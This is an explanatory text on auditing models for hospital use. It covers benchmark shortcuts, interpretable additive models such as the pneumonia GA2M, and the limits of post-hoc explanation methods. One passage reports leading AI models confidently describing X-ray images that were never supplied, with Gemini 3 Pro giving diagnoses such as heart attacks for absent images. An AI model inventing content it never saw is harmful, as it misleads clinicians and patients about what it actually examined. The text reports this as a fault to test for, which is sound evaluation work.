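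Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model that could not process images on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model came from the Qwen family and had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its success must have come from patterns in the questions and answers, so a hospital should not take a high score on this benchmark as proof that a model can read X-rays. But the result doesn't show that the other models ignored the images, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

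The way an assessor removes the image also affects the result. Some benchmark developers look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when the researchers left the image out and asked the question as usual. The researchers suspect that the model picks up extra cues when it answers as if an image were there, though they did not examine its internal workings. Asking for a guess would have missed some questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without an image.

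Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the rest. The method deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as flawed ones. If three models guessed independently among five answers, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, even if the questions contained no clues. All three models got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so these questions may be unusually hard or have misleading text. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores only allow comparisons among the models used in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks, which matters to anyone using a ranking to choose a model.

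Removing the image also directly tests how a model handles problems that can occur in use, such as a failed upload. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that they never supplied. On average, the leading models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, its answers included heart attacks and melanomas. Its written reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because the descriptions looked much like those it produced for real images. A hospital can test for this fault without working out how the model answers ordinary questions, because the right response to a missing image is to say that it is missing.

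The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their developers have all released newer ones since. The percentages may not hold for those, so an assessor would need to repeat the tests on the version the hospital plans to use.

### High benchmark scores and real work

A model may use the right evidence on a benchmark and still not be good enough at its intended job. The research group Epoch AI examined this by giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools.

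*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Shortcuts are only one possible reason that models with high index scores produce work that falls short. The index may instead give little weight to abilities that Epoch's work requires. A combined score can also hide differences even between benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares earlier versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

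The work tasks are a small sample from one organisation. The October round had 11, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in that round. Both averaged 65%, so the average did not show their different strengths in mathematics and software engineering.

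## Reading an interpretable model term by term

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues built a model from the pneumonia records. It was as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, and small enough to read in full.

### How the terms add up to a prediction

A generalized additive model gives each feature of a patient, such as age or temperature, its own curve. The model looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results together. Logistic regression does the same with straight lines, so if it treats each year after 60 as adding risk, it must treat each year after 20 as adding just as much. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also has terms for selected pairs of features:

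log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for features i and j together. The left-hand side is the log-odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/9, about −2.2. To turn a total s back into a probability, the model computes p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

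About one in ten of the pneumonia patients died, so the baseline log-odds are roughly −2.2. The age curve contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If every other term were zero, the younger patient's total would be −2.47, a risk of 7.8%, and the older patient's would be −1.85, a risk of 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7. One point would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

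*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this type, learns its curves. Starting from the baseline, the training program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using one feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model, then moves on to the next feature. After up to 5,000 rounds, it adds up all the trees for age to get the age curve. It then picks the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors and fits them in the same way. Ordinary boosted trees also add up many small trees, but each tree can use several features, so there is no separate curve for age.

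Finally, the program shifts each term so that its average over the training patients is zero. Otherwise, someone could add 1 to the age curve, subtract 1 from the baseline, and get the same predictions from a model that looks different. After the shift, a positive value means the feature raises the patient's log-odds above the average.

### Reading the pneumonia model

The records covered 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the regression, and when Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same ranges, its AUC was about 0.01 lower.

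The model has 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 pairs of features. The researchers prefer to show the terms of a model about this size in groups that doctors already know, such as history and laboratory tests. They sort the terms of a larger model by importance, for example by how far the AUC falls when a term is removed, or by the most a term can contribute for any one patient. An assessor looking for dangerous faults needs the second measure too, because a term that affects only a few patients barely changes the AUC.

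The reviewer can then check whether the direction of each term matches medical knowledge. Most do. For example, cancer, high fever and rapid breathing all raise the predicted risk. The exceptions are the suspicious terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. But a surprising direction is not always a fault. Another model in the same paper, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital, assigns lower risk to those with a very large number of outpatient visits. Many of these patients are on dialysis and come in once or twice a week, so they already get regular care.

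Sudden jumps also deserve attention, because bodies tend to age gradually and a jump may come from an institution's fixed cutoff. The pneumonia model's age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly to 66 and then quickly to about 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers trained 100 versions on resampled data to see how much the curve varied. It varied little around 67, so that jump may be real, and they suggest that retirement changed people's insurance or their willingness to seek care. It varied more around 86, where the jump may be an accident of the data or may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. Caruana warns in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy.

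Some parts of a curve rest on very few cases. The age curve falls above 100, but the records contain hardly anyone that old, and Caruana fixes this by forcing the curve never to go down. Hsiao and colleagues found a harder case in an EBM that predicts where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely, yet the model predicted a lower risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and only two of them had slid. Across the whole dataset 42% of sites slid, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the 21 sites were close together. The researchers suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected them. They replaced that part of the curve with one that follows the physics. The new curve should predict better elsewhere, but it may be wrong about those 21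 sites.

The heart rate curve revealed a problem with the data. The database stored normal heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. The model therefore had no training data in that range, which is where most patients' rates would fall if a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported true values.

For each oddity, the reviewer asks someone who knows the field what could have caused it and then decides what to do with the term.

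| What the reviewer finds | Likely cause | Reasonable response before use in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer raises risk | Cancer and its treatment weaken patients | Keep |
| Risk jumps at age 67 | Perhaps retirement or insurance | Keep for now, and see if the jump appears in other records |
| Risk falls after age 100 | Too few patients | Constrain the curve so that it never falls |
| No heart rates from 40 to 120 | Normal rates stored as zero | Convert new readings to the old code, or correct the data and retrain |
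| Asthma lowers risk | Prompt intensive care | Edit the term with doctors' help, or remove it |

The expert's answer is a hypothesis, since a doctor can probably think of a story for almost any curve. Caruana and colleagues list overfitting, correlation with other features and unmeasured causes as alternative explanations for details such as the jumps in the age curve.

### Repairing a term

Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients whose predicted risk of death is at least 8%. One patient has asthma, and the patient's other terms add up to −2.2, a risk of 10%. The asthma term contributes −0.3, which lowers the total to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6%, so the hospital would send the patient home. If a reviewer removes the asthma term, the total goes back to −2.2 and the hospital admits the patient.

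Removing the term stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but its predictions still don't account for how dangerous asthma is. In the invented hospital described earlier, 25% of asthma patients and 12% of the others would die if sent home, a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds. The right term there would be closer to +0.9 than to zero, and a term of +0.9 would put this patient's risk at 21%. A reviewer can redraw the term by hand, but the new value has to come from doctors or other studies, because the hospital's records reflect the care that asthma patients received.

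Removing the asthma term also changes predictions for patients without asthma. Each term averages zero across patients, so if the 10% with asthma get −0.3, everyone else gets about +0.03. Without the term, the predicted risk for a patient without asthma might drop from 8.1% to 7.9%, and the hospital would now send that patient home. It is worth listing every patient whose decision would change before accepting an edit.

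A correct repair can lower the test score, because asthma patients in the historical records did die less often. Hsiao and colleagues lost 4–5% in accuracy when they corrected their earthquake model. A reviewer who accepted only repairs that raise the score would keep the asthma fault. But a bad edit would lower the score too, so the drop doesn't show that a repair is right. Evidence for a repair has to come from outside the test data, for instance from doctors who can say how they treated asthma patients.

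Correlated features can also carry a bad pattern. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, because training could then attach much of the same pattern to wheezing or chronic lung disease, which are also among the 46 features. He would leave suspect features in, let the model learn the bad pattern where people can see it, and edit the model afterwards. Even with asthma in the data, correlated features can take on some of the pattern. If wheezing carried −0.25 of the patient's −0.3 and asthma only −0.05, removing the asthma term would leave the total at −2.45, a risk of 7.9%, and the patient would still go home.

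Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found a gap between men and women in an EBM that uses survey answers to identify people who have had a heart attack. At their chosen cutoff, the model caught 89.0% of the men's cases and 75.4% of the women's. Over repeated runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it to 4.3 points. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to features correlated with sex, and the model still had each person's height, for example. Adjusting the baseline separately for men and women reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

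*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an editing tool that can help by showing which other features are correlated with the part of a curve someone is about to change. In its example, editing a house-price model's term for high-quality houses would mostly affect newer houses. After removing an asthma term, a reviewer could also compare the predictions for asthma patients with those for other patients of similar age and test results. If the predictions for asthma patients were still lower, another term would probably be producing the pattern.

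### When there are too many terms

Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission within 30 days of discharge is far larger. They trained it on 195,901 patients, and it has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of boosted trees. Reading every term once, at a minute each, would take 74 hours, and the reader would then have to remember how the terms fit together.

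The researchers call this model intelligible, but they showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, which is almost 5 points above the baseline. That patient's six terms add up to about 1.5 points, less than a third of the difference. Four of the six are overlapping counts of the patient's hospital stays, over a lifetime and in the last twelve, six and three months. One recent stay affects all four, so no single curve shows how much a stay matters.

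The paper acknowledges that six terms can't fully describe the model, and adds that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. A doctor with time to study one case might manage that many, but an assessor has to approve the model for every patient. An assessor who examines only a handful of patients could easily miss a fault that affects a small group.

### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

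Rudin is stricter about what people can read, and wants models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. Her claim is about structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features like the pneumonia records. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict rearrest. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules using only age and past crimes was about as accurate. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three quarters of completed forms will contain at least one error.

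Rudin also argues that reading a model can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and processing it again.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why she expects simple models to do well. Many outcomes are partly random, so no model can predict them perfectly, and many quite different models score about the same. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The more equally good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. D'Amour and colleagues worried that with so many models, a developer might end up with one that fails in use, while Rudin sees a chance to choose one that people can check.

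Her argument applies only when outcomes are noisy and simple models can approximate complicated ones. She excludes images and language, where the right answer is seldom random and huge neural networks do best. She writes that those networks have made no progress on noisy problems and can't make any.

Recent benchmarks make it possible to test that. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 real datasets from 1,053 candidates and rated methods with the Elo system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that one method should beat the other about ten times out of eleven. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings as of October 2026. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, have the highest ratings. Such a network takes the labelled examples from a new dataset as part of its input and predicts new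 cases without further training.

| Method | Can a person read it? | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes, with few features | 949 | 35% |
| EBM | Yes, with few terms | 1,220 | 21% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,368 | 18% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,389 | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4% |

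The EBM, LightGBM and CatBoost figures are for single tuned models. Combining several EBMs raises the rating to 1,254, but a reviewer then has to read several models.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so the last column better shows how much performance is lost by choosing an EBM. Suppose the best method on a dataset has an AUC of 0.880, which leaves an error of 0.120. The average percentages would then put CatBoost at about 0.856, the EBM at 0.848 and Kumo-Tabular at 0.874. So an EBM typically performs slightly worse than boosted trees and noticeably worse than the best foundation models. Rudin's claim about neural networks on tabular data was too broad, although these are averages and her argument could still hold on many datasets.

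The heart attack survey is one of them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 people, and all ten had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and a foundation model called TabICL 0.8440. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model, since removing two features that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease, as the researchers did before calculating these figures, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The tie with TabICL is weaker evidence about today's best foundation models, because TabICL's rating in the October list was only 1,303.

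On other datasets, interpretable models predict clearly worse than opaque ones. In the earthquake study, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.92 and the EBM 0.88, before any repairs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves called splines. The splines may explain some of that second gap. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that curves built from boosted trees capture finer detail and predict better than splines. A spline model also did little better than logistic regression on the pneumonia records.

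A developer who tries only one interpretable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably ahead on yes-or-no outcomes. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any of the 16 methods loses by comparison.

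The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much that the only way to measure it is to train a strong opaque model on the same data and compare. Rudin and Caruana both recommend this, even though neither would deploy the opaque model in a high-stakes decision. Part of the opaque model's advantage may not be worth having, because faults like the asthma pattern also raise test scores. Any gap that remains after accounting for such faults means the interpretable model makes worse predictions for real patients, and the hospital has to weigh that against being able to check the model.

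### Searching for the largest disagreement

A computer can take over part of the reading. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose finding the case on which a new model differs most from one that people already trust:

maximum deviation = the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the new model, f₀ is the trusted reference, and D measures the difference between their predictions. The reference might be an established credit score, a small decision tree that experts have approved, or the version already in use. C is the set of cases to search, and it should include every case the model could conceivably receive, however rare, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, who may not appear in an ordinary test set.

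Interpretable models make it easy to search for the largest deviation from the reference model. With 46 features and ten possible values for each, there are 10⁴⁶ combinations, far too many to try. But in an additive model each feature contributes separately, so the highest possible total is the sum of the highest points on the curves, and the computer only has to check 460 values. If the reference is a decision tree, its prediction is constant within each branch, so the computer finds the additive model's highest and lowest predictions in every branch and keeps the largest difference from the tree's prediction. Pair terms complicate this because the same feature appears in several terms, so the computer can't maximise each one separately. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues can compute upper and lower limits on the deviation, but an exact answer may take too long.

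One test of the method used an explainable boosting machine that predicts who has a high income. The search singled out people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the model's curve for capital losses has a deep, narrow dip. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip is probably an artefact of the data.

In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave applicants a low chance of approval if their debt-to-income ratio was above 52%. Within this group, the EBM's predictions differed most from the tree's for applicants who had requested preapproval, because such a request greatly raised the EBM's predicted chance of approval. An expert might well prefer the tree's predictions here. The EBM looked better on another, broader group, where the tree gave every applicant a 65% chance of approval but the EBM gave much lower chances to those with high debts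 and small incomes. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, and warn against choosing models by minimizing it.

The search could help with a model that has too many terms to read, like the one for hospital readmission, if the hospital already has a risk score it trusts. But it would be a poor way to find the asthma fault. The logistic regression from the 1990s had learned the same pattern, so if it were used unrepaired as the reference, its predictions about asthma would have been similar to the new model's. Even with a sound reference, the search would probably have returned some more extreme case, because a shift from 10% to 7.6% is small.

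## Explaining an opaque model and checking the explanation

Software that reads X-rays for hospitals usually uses a neural network, because large networks do best on images. Reviewers then have to rely on post-hoc explanations. Four kinds are common, and each measures something different, so reviewers have to know which kind they have before drawing conclusions from it.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

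*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one case, runs the opaque model on each copy and fits a small linear model to the results. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches and paints over some of them in each copy. If painting over a patch tends to lower the model's score for "wolf" by 0.3, that patch gets a weight of about 0.3.

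"Why Should I Trust You?" is best known for its demonstration with a deliberately flawed classifier. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed people ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust fell sharply after they saw the explanations, although the sample was small.

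LIME can show a reviewer which parts of one input affect a prediction, but the result depends on how LIME alters those parts. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined the husky photograph and found that painting each snowy patch in its average colour leaves an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, so a low weight for the snow would not have shown that the classifier ignored it. Painting the patches black removes the snow but produces pictures unlike anything in the training data. LIME also chooses the altered copies it tests at random, so a second run can give different weights.

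### Dividing a prediction among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features of a case, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. The value for feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, p is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have this patient's values and the rest are filled in from other patients. φⱼ is the average amount that feature j adds to that prediction when the patient's features are revealed one by one, taken over all possible orders.

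Suppose an invented model uses only temperature and blood pressure, and a patient has a high fever and low blood pressure.

| Features set to this patient's values | Average predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Temperature only | 14% |
| Blood pressure only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

The fever adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12. Blood pressure adds 10 or 26, so its value is 18. The two values add up to the 30-point difference between the average prediction and this patient's. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, there are about 35 trillion sets of other features to consider for each feature, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample of these sets.

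Replacing this patient's temperature with other patients' would lower the average prediction by 20 points, from 40% to 20%, so the 12 points don't measure how much the prediction would change without the fever. They also don't measure how treatment would affect the patient. A drug that brought the fever down would lower the model's prediction, but if it didn't treat the infection, the patient might be in as much danger as before.

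The age curve in the additive pneumonia model shows how predicted risk changes with age, which a single patient's Shapley value does not. If we set aside the model's pair terms and work in log-odds, the Shapley value for age is the height of the curve at the patient's age. The curve is below zero for patients under 50 and above zero at 86. A patient at the age where it crosses zero would get a Shapley value of about zero, even though predicted risk is rising with age at that point.

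*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of the entry criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival results. The paper shows that this does not follow in general.

Reviewers can also go wrong by generalising from one case. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one sentence, "memorable" had a Shapley value of 0.48, which suggests that strongly positive words raise the prediction a lot. But across the whole collection, only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" had a value of 0.48 or more. For the rule to hold for 90% of these words, it had to allow any value from −0.01 to 1. A reviewer can conclude little more from that range than that positive words seldom lower the prediction.

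### Heat maps and counterfactuals

Heat maps colour each pixel of an image by how much it seems to matter to the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a small change in a pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients at points between a baseline image, often a black one, and the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's values in the two images. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels.

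In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a model that detects smiles. They added a watermark to every photograph and usually made it bolder on the smiling faces. The heat maps highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces they barely highlighted the mouth. A map like this gives a reviewer good reason to suspect that the model relies on the watermark. But a map shows only where the model is sensitive. If a tissue's texture and colour cover the same area of a medical image, a reviewer can't easily tell from the map which one the model is responding to. A sensible map for one patient is also weak evidence that the model is sound, because that patient's image may not contain a shortcut that the model uses in other images.

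A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that changes the model's decision. The program looks for a small, realistic change, and the reviewer compares the two versions. For the smile detector, one counterfactual turned up the corners of the mouth, and another made the watermark bolder without changing the face. The second is direct evidence of a fault, because the model's decision changed even though the expression stayed the same.

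Finding good counterfactuals is hard because faint noise that means nothing to a person can often change a network's output. Programs that generate counterfactuals try to avoid this by keeping the altered image similar to the training images. One sensible counterfactual doesn't rule out worse ones, so a reviewer needs several for each case. A counterfactual also describes only the model, so for a loan applicant it may show that a higher income would change the decision, but not that the applicant would then repay.

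### Looking for a planted signal

In the husky experiment, the designers had planted the fault themselves and knew what a good explanation should highlight. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a false signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They then added the signal to new images that the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the signal, they counted the model as relying on it. The comparison models' predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

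The team tried TCAV, influence functions and four kinds of heat map. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The team used influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When the researchers gave the models tagged hand X-rays, the heat maps highlighted the tag. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated images score near zero. Maps from the model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from the sound model scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images, so a reviewer could easily have wrongly concluded that it used the tag too. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map scored slightly higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). No heat map method reliably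 revealed the blur.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart.

The team compared heat maps from the two models on images without the tag, to imitate a reviewer who doesn't suspect it. They concluded that the maps gave no warning. The scores are less clear-cut, because three of the four methods produced maps with only weak similarity between the two models (0.35 to 0.39). But a reviewer normally has only one model and so couldn't see this difference, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

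The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. They warned only some participants about possible false signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
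|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV helped somewhat, lowering its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Seeing the influential training images made people equally lukewarm about both models.

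Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible signal the reviewer already suspects. To do that, the reviewer has to choose images that contain the signal and explain the prediction for the class linked to that signal.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts with explanations

Reviewers can look for unsuspected signals by examining thousands of heat maps together. SpRAy, one method for doing this, computes a map for every image and groups similar maps, so images on which the model used a watermark might form their own cluster. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in a larger comparison of methods for correcting shortcuts.

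The test was deliberately hard. Four of the five tasks had two versions of the data, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. The shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in the first version and in about three quarters in the second. The rarest combinations, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark in the first version, had only eight training images and two validation images. SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine datasets, but the groups were consistently accurate only for simple drawings of squares in which the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In one set of smile photographs, it flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did.

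Some clusters reflected real patterns that the researchers had not intended, such as a black bar across some tissue slides. Finding such patterns could help a reviewer who doesn't already suspect a specific problem. But Delzer and Bender usually had to adjust many settings and draw the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated their results.

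They had more success with correction. Their best method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates counterfactuals and asks an expert whether each one has really changed class. If the program has only made the watermark bolder, the expert says the face is still not smiling. CFKD then adds the altered photograph to the training data with its original label and partly retrains the model. The table compares CFKD with Group DRO, a standard method that uses no explanations and gives extra weight to the groups with the most errors. Where a task had two versions, the table shows the one with the 98% match. All scores except those in the first column of figures are averages over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

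| Task and shortcut | Validation accuracy before correction | Average group accuracy before | After Group DRO | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiles, watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer in tissue, colour of the slide | 99.0% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
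| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine datasets. But its expert was another neural network, trained on balanced data that a hospital with this problem would not have. On the second version of the cancer data, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% with CFKD, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers inspected the altered slides but couldn't work out what had gone wrong, partly because judging the slides takes a pathologist's training.

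*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method meant to show where in an image a suspected shortcut lies. It was designed for signals that people can't see, such as traces of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. OSCAR compares three models: the one under review, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one that predicts sex.

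OSCAR divides the heat maps into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each model across the whole test set. It then takes the rankings for the reviewed model and the model that predicts sex, removes the part of each that the balanced model's ranking can explain, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the reviewed model differs from the balanced model in ways that make it more like the model that predicts sex.

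In one experiment, nearly all the training X-rays with fluid around the lungs came from women and nearly all the others from men. The correlation was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more men with fluid and women without it. A common alternative check tests whether sex can be predicted from a model's internal features, but a model can carry this information without using it for the diagnosis. The check barely distinguished the biased model from the balanced one, with AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909 for the first type of network.

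The team then reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR had identified. This raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% in a model that recognised blond hair and used gender as a shortcut. When the same mask values were shifted to other places, accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the location mattered. On chest X-rays, the same step raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and lowered it slightly for the other. The high correlations for the X-rays are harder to interpret because acting on them helped so little.

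OSCAR requires each patient's sex and enough balanced data to train a second model. A hospital with both could instead compare accuracy in each group. This is simpler and would reveal that something is wrong, but OSCAR also provides a map of where to look.

### What an attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem seen where the age curve crosses zero is general for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

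To see the idea of the proof, suppose two models use a single feature, a blood test result. Each predicts a 30% risk for a patient whose result is 5, and 10% on average, so completeness requires an attribution of +20 points in both. But if the result rose to 6, one model could predict 40% and the other 20%, as long as they also differed elsewhere so that their averages stayed equal. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, always contains pairs like this, for any attribution and any local behaviour the reviewer wants to tell apart. In the worst case, then, a reviewer who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess whether raising a feature raises the prediction, or whether the feature matters near this case at all.

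This result covers every model that a network could represent, but training might never produce the ones on which attributions fail. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and compared the attributions with how each network's output changed when they altered a feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did well on images. The image test was harsh because it measured the effect of single pixels, while reviewers look at whole regions.

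Explanation methods also give conflicting results, and sometimes a single method's results change with its settings. Integrated Gradients gave different results when the baseline changed, and nobody could have known in advance which baseline was right. Shapley values depend on how the program fills in missing features. Drawing them from similar patients instead of all patients can give a large value to a feature that the model never uses.

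Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. For the patient at the age where the pneumonia curve crosses zero, the gradient is positive and the Shapley value is zero, because the gradient measures the curve's slope and the Shapley value measures its height. Averaging the two would be meaningless. A reviewer who wants to know how a small change in age would affect the prediction needs the gradient.

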